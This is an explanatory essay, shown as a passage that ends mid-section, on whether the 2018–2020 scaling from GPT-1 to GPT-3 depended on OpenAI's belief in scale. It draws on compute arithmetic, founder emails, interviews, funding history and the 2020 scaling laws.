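# Did the Scaling of Language Models from 2018 to 2020 Depend on OpenAI's Conviction?

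## What was the scaling push, and what would it mean for it to depend on OpenAI?

Between June 2018 and May 2020 the research organisation OpenAI trained three language models, GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, roughly 1,500 times as many. Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft were also training increasingly large language models in this period, but GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest comparable model anyone else had announced.

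People disagree about OpenAI's effect on the pace of AI. Some think bigger models were coming anyway, because hardware was getting cheaper and a good design was public, and OpenAI just got there first. Others think richer companies passed up the same step because they did not share OpenAI's unusual belief in making models bigger. Choosing between these views requires knowing what OpenAI scaled up and being clear about what "depend" means.

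### Language models and the transformer

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The probability of a whole passage is the product of these predictions:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

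A program writes text by picking a token from the predicted distribution, adding it to the end and repeating. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the token that actually came next in real text gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, so almost all text can be used for training. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that the model was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text.

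Learning to predict text would not obviously teach a network anything except style. Radford, Wu and colleagues gave a reason to expect more in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation in brackets, and a model has to be able to translate to predict such pages well. They called this a speculation and tested it.

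Earlier networks for text were mostly recurrent. They processed a sentence one position at a time, and the state at each position depended on the state at the previous one, so the computer could not start on the fiftieth word until it had finished the forty-ninth. This made poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training, because GPUs get their speed from doing many calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design from Google that replaced recurrence with "attention". For each position, the network computes a weight for each of the other positions and takes a weighted average of the information there. It can do this for all positions at once. In a language model, each position may draw only on earlier ones, and a single pass over a passage produces a prediction for every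 token in it.

Vaswani and colleagues built the original transformer for translation and tried it in several sizes. On their English-to-German development set, the 65-million-parameter version scored 25.8 on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, and a 213-million-parameter version scored 26.4. The larger version also trained for three times as many steps, so the gain can't be credited to size alone, but they remarked that, "as expected, bigger models are better". Researchers in 2017 could expect size to help without any special theory, but how far to push it was an open question.

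### What training costs

The cost of training depends on the number of parameters and on the number of tokens that pass through the network. When a token goes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a change in each parameter would change the error, and this costs about twice as much again: four more operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrive in this way at the standard rule:

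training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), reports 3.14 × 10^23 operations, because it starts from the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters. This total leaves out the attention step itself, which the paper puts at usually less than 10% of the computation. Researchers often express such numbers in petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so a single machine of that speed would have needed about ten years. The large transformer of 2017 took 2.3 × 10^19 operations by Vaswani and colleagues' estimate, so GPT-3 used nearly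 14,000 times as much computation.

### From the transformer to GPT-3

The way people used trained models changed as the models grew. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the GPT-1 paper, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a model in two stages. They pre-trained it to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of one task, such as answering exam questions about a passage. The fine-tuned models beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 datasets. Google's *BERT* (2018) used the same two stages, with a separate fine-tuned copy of the model for each task.

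Radford, Wu and colleagues dropped the second stage with GPT-2. They put the task into the prompt and let the model continue the text. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, without changing the model's parameters. This is called few-shot learning. It matters because fine-tuning usually needs thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and a new set for every task.

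Other companies were building language models at the same time. The chip maker NVIDIA described its model in *Megatron-LM* (2019). Google presented T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) and, three months later, the chatbot Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* dates from 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). Where a group trained several sizes, the table gives the largest.

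| Date | Builder | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google | Transformer | 213 million |
| June 2018 | OpenAI | GPT-1 | 117 million |
| October 2018 | Google | BERT | 340 million |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
| September 2019 | NVIDIA | Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 billion |
| January 2020 | Google | Meena | 2.6 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 billion |
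| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion |

Parameter counts are a rough guide to effort, because a small model trained for a long time can take more computation than a big one trained briefly. Microsoft trained Turing-NLG for 300,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 157 billion tokens in total. By the rule above, that took 1.6 × 10^22 operations. T5 is a third smaller, yet Brown and colleagues put it at 3.3 × 10^22, about twice as much, because Google trained it on a trillion tokens. They use 3 in place of 6 for T5, since its two-part design applies only half of the parameters to any one token.

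### Three questions, and three things to imagine away

The question of whether scaling depended on OpenAI combines three questions: whether anyone else would have trained a model of GPT-3's size, how much later they would have done it, and whether it would have been the same kind of model.

Whether the scaling would have happened at all without OpenAI is the easiest question. The table lists four organisations, all but one of them large companies, and computation was getting cheaper, so it is hard to imagine that nobody else would ever have reached 175 billion parameters. Most of the disagreement is about how long the delay would have been, with estimates from months to years, and what kind of model would have been built.

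The kind of model matters because size alone does not determine what a model can do or what its builders notice. A mixture of experts sends each token through only a small part of the network, so it can have an enormous number of parameters and still take only modest compute to train, whereas a dense model like GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token. Purpose matters too, because a company could train a huge model for translation, or fine-tune it for every test, and never find out whether it learns from examples in a prompt. Such learning is also easy to miss in small models. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt lowered the accuracy of their smallest model by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%. A lab that tried prompting with examples only at small scale would have had good reason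 to drop it.

The answers also depend on which events we imagine removing from history. If OpenAI never trains GPT-3 but everything else stays the same, GPT-2 is still public, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG still exist, and Kaplan and colleagues have still published equations for how much a larger model should improve. The other labs lack only GPT-3's demonstration that a much larger model does improve.

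If OpenAI had trained neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3, several rows of the table would be doubtful. *Megatron-LM* describes its 8.3-billion-parameter model in the abstract as "similar to GPT-2". Microsoft then built Turing-NLG on NVIDIA's framework and copied Megatron-LM's training settings to make the results comparable. Both models followed from GPT-2, so they are weak evidence about what would have happened without it. But NVIDIA also trained a 3.9-billion-parameter model patterned on BERT, which suggests that it would have built a large model anyway, though perhaps one for fine-tuning rather than prompting.

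Or suppose nobody founds OpenAI in 2015. This also removes GPT-1 and the scaling equations, but not the people behind them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and an author of all three GPT papers, came from Google and might have argued for the same experiments there, with more computers but possibly less freedom to use them. This removal is the most speculative because it also changes five years of decisions by people outside OpenAI.

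Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. If two neighbours see smoke and both ring the fire brigade at noon, either call would have been enough to send the engine at the same time, so its leaving did not depend on either caller alone. If one neighbour would not have noticed the smoke until 12:20, the other's call made the engine leave twenty minutes earlier. And if one rang only because she heard the other shouting, neither would have rung without him, so the engine's leaving did depend on him.

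A list of large models from several companies fits all of these accounts until we know why each company built its models. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 at the end of a staged release, it noted that larger language models had come out since August. It had also written in the original announcement that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results. Both remarks are evidence that others could follow, but the capacity to reproduce a published result is weak evidence that they would have started without OpenAI.

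### What counts as conviction

Scaling might have depended on OpenAI for reasons other than its conviction, such as better engineers, more money to spend on scaling, or good luck. The claim that it depended on conviction is testable only if conviction means something narrower than enthusiasm, namely a willingness to commit a large share of an organisation's resources to scaling before results had shown that it would be worthwhile.

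The share of a laboratory's resources matters more than the sum, because an amount that Google could spend on a side project might be a serious bet for a small laboratory. Timing matters too, because spending on an approach already shown to work is ordinary investment. In early 2020, scaling had not yet been shown to work, at least to outsiders. Turing-NLG had twice the parameters of Megatron-LM but did only 1.5 percentage points better on LAMBADA, and Brown and colleagues cite researchers who concluded from this that further expansion by orders of magnitude was the wrong path. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern defends the view that simple networks become generally intelligent when they are large enough and learn from enough data, but admits to having expected that further scaling would be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters, because the results from T5, Meena, Megatron-LM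 and Turing-NLG looked as if the gains were tailing off. OpenAI may have known more from its own smaller experiments, and the stronger that evidence was, the less conviction GPT-3 required.

Comparing OpenAI with other organisations helps to separate conviction from other explanations. A former researcher at DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, assumes in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* that DeepMind had the technical ability and resources to build large language models. If so, talent and money cannot fully explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 and DeepMind did not. Hardware does not seem to explain it either, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster provided by Microsoft, which had just finished a large language model of its own. Luck is harder to rule out. A good outcome does not show that the decision behind it was well founded, and a laboratory that had trained a giant model for some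 other purpose could have discovered few-shot learning by accident, without any conviction. The relevant evidence is therefore what OpenAI's leaders believed before the results came in and how much they committed to that belief. The GPT-3 paper gives one indication of how much they committed. A bug in the data filter had let some of the test material into the training text, and Brown and colleagues did not retrain the model because it would have cost too much.

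## What did OpenAI believe, and what did it stake on the belief?

By the middle of 2017, OpenAI's leaders believed that progress in AI depended on much larger experiments, and they were looking for the money to run them. But they expected the results to come mainly from game-playing programs. Language became OpenAI's main project only after GPT-2.

The best evidence for this order of events is the founders' email. Sutskever and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, wrote regularly to Elon Musk, their co-founder and main early donor. Musk later sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI (2024) published part of the correspondence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Other emails came out as court exhibits, and GeekWire describes one batch as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. Since both sides chose emails that helped them, a missing email proves little.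 But the founders wrote these emails before they knew how GPT-3 would turn out, so hindsight could not have shaped what they wrote, as it could in later interviews.

### From missing ideas to missing hardware

Colleagues remember Sutskever as a believer in scale from the start. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, met him shortly before OpenAI began. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* that one of the first things Sutskever said to him was "The models, they just want to learn." David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI, recalls in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that Sutskever kept insisting that data centres would cover the world.

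Sutskever's emails are less consistent. In February 2016 Musk suggested that linking many deep networks sounded like the right approach. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He added that computers might also be too slow, but there was no way to tell. He thought big clusters were well worth having but less important than the people who produce ideas.

Sixteen months later he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. The change came mostly from engineering. Previously, a laboratory could use a large cluster to run more experiments at once but not to run a bigger one, so a university group could keep up with Google. By June 2017 several groups had worked out how to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, so they could run one 100 times bigger than a single machine could in a similar time.

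OpenAI had also seen the effect while training a program to play Dota 2, a competitive video game. Sutskever reported that adding processors improved its play. Lawler and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial of Musk's lawsuit, quote Brockman's testimony that the first version trained on 16 processor cores, that the team doubled the number every week, and that the program kept getting twice as good. Brockman added that they had expected this to "peter out". If he remembers correctly, the Dota team came to believe in scale only after the program kept improving longer than they had expected.

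In July 2017 Sutskever wrote an email headed "The business of building AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do). He argued that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed modern hardware. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it over the next year, and he wanted spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion in total.

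This belief was strong and well ahead of the evidence, but it was less bold than the scaling hypothesis, which expects a known algorithm to become generally able just by growing. Sutskever still listed several missing ideas, including how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. He compared computers to particle accelerators, because physicists need a big enough accelerator to find out how the universe works but still have to do the physics. Similarly, he thought researchers would find the right algorithms if they could run big enough experiments in 7–10 days.

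Sutskever's forecasts suggest that the belief gave him little guidance about what to pursue. He expected that within three years AI would completely solve robotics, prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and that there would be convincing chatbots. By July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, only the chatbots were close.

People outside OpenAI could share its belief in scale without thinking it should try to fund that scale independently. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a January 2018 email to Musk from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left for Tesla. Karpathy strongly suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient", but he concluded that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google and should attach itself to Tesla.

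### Language was a smaller bet

OpenAI's work on language began with one researcher's project. In April 2017 Alec Radford, later the first author of the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers, published a result with Sutskever and another colleague. They had trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that a single unit in the network, which they called the sentiment neuron, tracked whether a review was favourable, even though they had trained the network without labels for this. The network had learned something about meaning because meaning helps to predict text, an idea that GPT-2 later tested on a larger scale.

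Sutskever's update to Musk two months later covered Dota, the rapid learning of new games, and a robot hand that was to solve a Rubik's cube or spin a pen. He also included a section on self-play, which he called "a key path to AGI". In self-play, copies of a program compete with each other, so they always face an opponent of their own strength. The closest project to language was an experiment in which game agents invented their own signals. He may have left out the sentiment neuron because it was already public, but he didn't mention any follow-up either, unless it was among the unnamed "cool smaller projects".

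The priorities were much the same in January 2018, when Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had a credible path to its goal through self-play. Brockman thought that Dota and DeepMind's Go program had validated this approach. Shivon Zilis kept Musk informed about OpenAI, and in April, two months before GPT-1 appeared, she told him that the Dota program's sharp improvement was making people there worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

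According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), Brockman testified that Musk, OpenAI's main donor, had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. Another account of the testimony, *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, identifies Radford as the researcher Musk criticized and adds that he nearly left AI research. Brockman was a defendant and had a reason to make Musk look impatient, so the details deserve some caution. If the story is roughly true, OpenAI nearly lost the person behind its language models, and its general belief in scale might not have made up for his absence.

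Even in December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Altman's update to Musk started with a final Dota tournament and robot-hand demonstrations. Then he wrote that OpenAI was "also making fast progress on language" and that he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot the following year. His larger hope was that learning from unlabelled data would lead to models that could do hard things. By this time OpenAI had several scaling bets, and language was a promising one.

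### When did Amodei become convinced?

Amodei wrote the best-known early statement of the belief, a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The memo's argument was that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter a lot. He thinks he listed seven:

- the amount of raw compute
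- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long training lasts
- a training objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or winning a game
- two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

The memo covered robotics and game-playing as well as language. It was closer to the scaling hypothesis than Sutskever's email was, because it gave new algorithms a smaller role.

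The memo's date determines whether Amodei predicted what GPT-1 would begin to show or already had its results in front of him. He told Patel that he has held the same hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, which would mean June 2018 or later. He then said that Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", an essay on why methods that exploit more computation tend to win, followed a couple of years later. Sutton published it in March 2019, which points back to 2017. Perhaps Amodei wrote a first version in 2017 and revised it, or is thinking of when colleagues first saw GPT-1 inside OpenAI. Without a dated copy, we cannot know.

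He has also given several dates for his own conviction. In 2023 he told Patel that he formed his view gradually from 2014 to 2017, starting with speech-recognition experiments at Baidu, and that GPT-1 "really solidified and convinced me". A month or so later, when asked in Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, what had given him so much confidence, he said that "the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019". In 2026 he recalled that he "wasn't sure" when he first saw the scaling in 2019, and considered it a 50/50 proposition.

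These answers may all be honest, and they are consistent if each refers to a different claim. He could have believed by 2017 that larger networks improve steadily at whatever they are trained to do, by 2018 that language was a good thing to train them on, and in 2019 that this had an even chance of leading to AI as able as human experts. But on this reading, his earliest belief was the most general, and the belief that would justify spending half a laboratory's computers on one language model came later, after two such models had worked.

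Amodei seems to remember what he saw better than when he came to believe it. He recalls that GPT-2's translations into French were almost worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. The GPT-2 paper roughly confirms this, reporting a score of 5 BLEU for English to French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution. He makes a small mistake about GPT-1, which he thinks learned from fan fiction, while the paper says it was trained on unpublished books. But once a belief has proved correct, people easily think they held it earlier than they did, and the head of an AI company benefits from being seen as having predicted the future early. His admission that he was unsure in 2019 is more credible than his claim to have known in 2017, because it is less flattering to him.

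Luan similarly admits that, although OpenAI had conviction about data centres and scale, "it wasn't until we started seeing results" that the direction became clear.

### What justified each model?

OpenAI hardly needed to believe in scale to train GPT-1. The model was about half the size of the large transformer that Google had trained a year earlier. OpenAI said pre-training took one month on eight GPUs, a little over 1% of the 600 that Sutskever had counted in its cluster the previous summer.

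GPT-1 gave researchers a reason to build larger language models. Before it, improving a language model mainly made it better at modeling language. Amodei says GPT-1 convinced him because the same model could do many other tasks with a little fine-tuning, so getting the language model right was "sort of halfway to everywhere". That made size worth testing, but GPT-1's results could not show how much size would help.

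GPT-2 had 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1. OpenAI also switched the training data from books to web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei told Patel that earlier models, including GPT-1, were trained on narrow collections of text and did not generalise well to other kinds, and that this improved only with a broad scrape of the internet. So part of the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2 came from better data, and it isn't possible to separate the effects of data and size by comparing these two models alone.

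The GPT-2 paper did separate them, because Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four sizes of model on the same text. They found that performance across tasks rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, so each doubling brought a similar gain. Even the largest model had not learned all it could from its training text. OpenAI therefore had good grounds in early 2019 for a bigger model.

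Not everyone found these grounds persuasive. As Amodei tells it, researchers at OpenAI gave GPT-2 five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth sentence in English, and were amazed that it produced any French at all. Others saw "a bot that translates really badly". Both descriptions were accurate. OpenAI's staff cared more about how the models were improving than about how well GPT-2 translated, though someone who needed a translator would sensibly have cared more about its current quality. At this point the belief did go beyond the evidence, in the sense that OpenAI relied on it to choose which part of the evidence to act on.

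GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Most of its training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and an enlarged set of pages linked from Reddit. By then OpenAI also had its January 2020 equations for how prediction error falls with size. But Amodei told Patel that although the average error is very predictable, it is hard to say when a model will learn arithmetic or programming.

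The leader of the GPT-3 project was surprised that the model could write simple Python programs. He estimated that Python made up only 0.1% to 1% of the text OpenAI had scraped, and nobody had made a special effort to teach it. He took this as a sign that larger models would get good at reasoning. But he also remembers wondering in 2020 whether it would be more efficient to keep enlarging the models or to add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying to achieve a goal. He expected plain scaling to keep working, but he was not sure it was the best way forward.

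### How much did OpenAI stake?

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported in the newsletter Big Technology in 2025 that OpenAI gave Amodei 50–60% of the whole company's compute for GPT-3. He interviewed more than two dozen people, including Amodei and former colleagues, but he doesn't name a source for the figure or say what period it covers. Half of the company's compute for the weeks of the final training run would be a much smaller commitment than half for a year. Either way, GPT-3 would have displaced a lot of other research, and this is the clearest sign that OpenAI acted on its conviction about language.

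The cost in dollars is also uncertain. Kantrowitz puts the project at "tens of millions of dollars". A rough calculation gives much less for the final run alone. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations on NVIDIA's V100 GPUs. If each GPU managed 3 × 10^13 operations a second and cost $1.50 an hour, then

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.05 × 10^10 GPU-seconds ≈ 2.9 million GPU-hours ≈ $4.4 million.

At $3 an hour, the cost would be $8.7 million. Smaller trial models, failed runs, data preparation and salaries could account for much of the difference, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

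OpenAI could not easily have afforded this from donations. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists OpenAI's tax returns, which record income of about $13 million in 2016 and about $33 million in 2017. A $30 million project would have used up nearly all of the 2017 income, but only 3% of the $1 billion that Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest. OpenAI staked a lot of computing time and researchers' attention on GPT-3, but by the time it trained the model, a failure would probably not have ruined the company.

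Earlier decisions put more at risk, and OpenAI made them before it had much to show in language. In July 2017 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should start combining research and hardware in a for-profit company in 2018. By August 2018 it had terms ready for investors, with a warning that they should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". In a draft announcement of March 2019 Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to need many billions of dollars, in large part for computing, and could not raise that much as a nonprofit. Its leaders had agreed to change the nature of the organisation to pay for scale, and they began planning the change before GPT-1 existed. These decisions fit the strict meaning of conviction better than GPT-3 does. However, the conviction was about compute in general, and the evidence for it came largely from Dota.

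OpenAI's commitment to compute had limits. According to OpenAI, Musk offered in early 2018 to fold the laboratory into Tesla, with a budget that would start at a billion dollars and grow exponentially. The team would have had good reason to accept if they had valued compute above everything, but they did not want to work at Tesla and spent months looking for money elsewhere.

Microsoft's behaviour helps to show what language results were worth. In 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. Between August 2017 and January 2018, while OpenAI was spending heavily on Dota, Microsoft executives discussed a request from Altman for further discounts, which Sherwood News describes as worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and were sceptical. Windows Central reports that Altman offered to share OpenAI's technology in return for more sponsorship of the Dota research, and that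 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was not sure what the company would gain.

By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind. In an email that Internal Tech Emails published as *Microsoft CTO*, he admitted he had been highly dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over games. "That was a mistake," he wrote, explaining that the laboratories had since applied the same infrastructure to language. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, forwarded the email to the head of finance as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Luan remembers flying to Seattle for the final pitch and demonstrating a slightly larger version of GPT-2, after a sleepless night worrying about what Nadella and Scott might type into it.

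GPT-2 was one of several reasons Microsoft invested. Neowin's *Microsoft feared falling behind Google's AI advances, internal emails reveal* quotes Scott's estimate that Microsoft was "multiple years behind" its competitors in the scale of its machine learning, and he was also impressed by Google's language models. But Microsoft had hesitated when OpenAI was mainly showing its work on a game, and a year and a half later it paid for the hardware that GPT-3 needed. Outsiders financed the increase in scale after seeing results, even if OpenAI's founders had wanted to scale up sooner.

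### Did OpenAI gamble because it had to?

OpenAI also had reasons to take large risks that did not depend on being sure about scale. Luan says that one of his jobs was to explain what made OpenAI technically different from a smaller version of Google Brain, then Google's main AI research group. His answer was to move from many small projects to what he calls "giant swings and bets", where the team chose a big scientific result and pursued it whether or not the method was new.

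Emails from the time support him. In February 2016 Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months to show talented people that OpenAI was "for real". In July 2017 the first item on Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed was to have the best AI results each year, and he expected its funding to grow with them. By the end of 2018 Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources.

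A laboratory in this position can sensibly bet on a project it expects to fail. Suppose its leaders think that ordinary research gives them a 5% chance of mattering and that one enormous project gives them 20%. They should choose the project, even though they think it has an 80% chance of failing. Google, which would matter either way, had much less to gain from the same odds. On this view, OpenAI could act on a weaker belief in scaling than its rivals would have needed. That would fit with Amodei's even odds in 2019.

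But the need to stand out doesn't explain why OpenAI chose to scale language models. It would have justified any ambitious project, and for several years it justified Dota and the robot hand. It explains GPT-3 especially poorly. Luan says that he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he thought Google was probably doing the same work and would finish first. A laboratory that mainly wanted to be different would have been unlikely to pick a project that one of its own leaders thought its largest rival was duplicating. OpenAI's position made a big gamble attractive, and its experience with Dota suggested betting on scale. GPT-1 and GPT-2 then led it to apply that bet to language.

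## What did the 2020 scaling laws add to the decision to train GPT-3?

OpenAI's evidence from GPT-2 that size helped came from only four models. During 2019, a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish measured the effect across models that differed in size by a factor of about two million, and fitted equations to the results. OpenAI could use the equations to forecast how much better a larger model would predict text, and to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. The forecast was largely accurate, but the recommended division was partly wrong, which contributed to GPT-3's unusual ratio of model size to training data.

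### Three curves

Kaplan was a theoretical physicist who had just moved into AI. He says in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (Kaplan, 2025) that the work began with "the dumbest possible question". People kept saying that big data was important and that larger models did better, and he wanted to know how much each mattered.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of GPT-2's web text. They scored each model by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 nats, and one that always assigns it 20% has a loss of 1.6 nats.

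They found one equation for each of the three things a laboratory can buy more of, and each equation holds when the other two are not in short supply:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 for a model with N parameters

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 for a dataset of D tokens

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 for C petaflop/s-days of compute, divided in the best way between size and data

These are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Baidu had already published similar curves in 2017, but Kaplan and colleagues covered transformers and used the curves to work out how to allocate compute.

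The exponents are small, so loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving it takes 2^20 times as much, or about a million. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns that large increases in compute may bring only modest reductions in loss. It also treats a scaling law as a local fit to the data rather than a universal theorem.

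The researchers also found that a network's proportions hardly affected its loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Although the models had trained only on web pages, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on web pages as they grew. A laboratory that believed these results could spend more on enlarging its existing design without first finding a better one. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which uses GPT-2's design with a change to the attention step.

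### A forecast for GPT-3

The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, about the same as GPT-2. For a model with 175 billion, the first equation predicts that the loss will fall to

(175 / 1.5)^−0.076 = 116.7^−0.076 ≈ 0.70

of its previous value, from 2.30 nats to 1.60. Roughly speaking, the model would go from giving the right token a probability of 10% to giving it 20%.

That is the best case, because the equation assumes unlimited text and training that continues until the model stops improving. The compute equation is more realistic. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days it gives

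(3.1 × 10^8 / 3,640)^0.050 ≈ 1.76 nats.

The two figures are consistent. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that an efficient training run should stop when the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach if training continued, and 10% above 1.60 is 1.76.

OpenAI could therefore estimate how much it would gain before it spent the money. Brown (2020), in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, compares the equations to a production function in economics, which gives the output a firm can expect from a given mix of inputs. Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper and also had a small part in the scaling-law work. The equations were also useful during training. The early part of a run roughly predicts the rest, so engineers can notice a run is going badly before paying for all of it.

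But no customer wants a lower loss for its own sake. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the same improvement could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a new ability that matters in only a few places. Kaplan and colleagues made this point by comparing the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which technologies are behind it.

The forecast was of average loss, and nobody could have used it to predict how GPT-3's results would differ between tasks. TriviaQA and Natural Questions both test general knowledge, and GPT-3 had to answer from memory. Brown and colleagues report that, with worked examples in the prompt, it scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, well above the 60.5% of a version of Google's T5 fine-tuned for such questions. On Natural Questions it scored 29.9%, below the same T5's 36.6%. On natural language inference, where a model has to judge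 whether one sentence follows from another, Brown said that GPT-3 was at the level of random guessing.

The study contained one clue about few-shot learning. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss separately for each position in a passage and found that models predict later tokens better because they have more text to go on. Larger models gained more from the extra text. Brown says this is basically what became in-context learning in GPT-3, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. So OpenAI had some reason to expect that a larger model would make better use of examples, but not that it would succeed on any particular task.

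### Would the line stay straight?

GPT-3 was far outside the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested. The main reason to trust the forecast anyway was that the trend had already held over six orders of magnitude in model size. Kaplan argues that a trend that holds over many orders of magnitude will probably continue well beyond them, and GPT-3 required it to hold for only two more.

The main reason for doubt was that nobody knew why the equations worked. Kaplan and colleagues said that without a solid theoretical understanding, it was hard to know when to trust them. The equations also contradicted each other at large scale. Under the paper's advice on how to use compute, the amount of text grows slowly as compute increases, and the data equation limits how low the loss can go with that much text. At some point the compute equation predicts a loss below this limit, so at least one of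 the equations has to fail by then. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. GPT-3 took 3,640, so by OpenAI's own estimate the trend could have broken before GPT-3 was finished.

Tom Brown remembers thinking there was about a 60% chance that GPT-3 would follow the curve. He says the physicists had more trust in "the law of straight lines". He already knew the result when he said this, but it was only a few months old, and people who want to look prescient usually claim more than 60% confidence. Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

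### Why one very large model?

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the same amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Researchers usually chose a fairly small model and trained it until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues found this inefficient because larger models learned more from each token. It was better to train a large model and stop early. By their estimate, a model 2.7 times as large could reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

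They then asked how the best size changes with the budget and found

best size ∝ C^0.73, best amount of data ∝ C^0.27.

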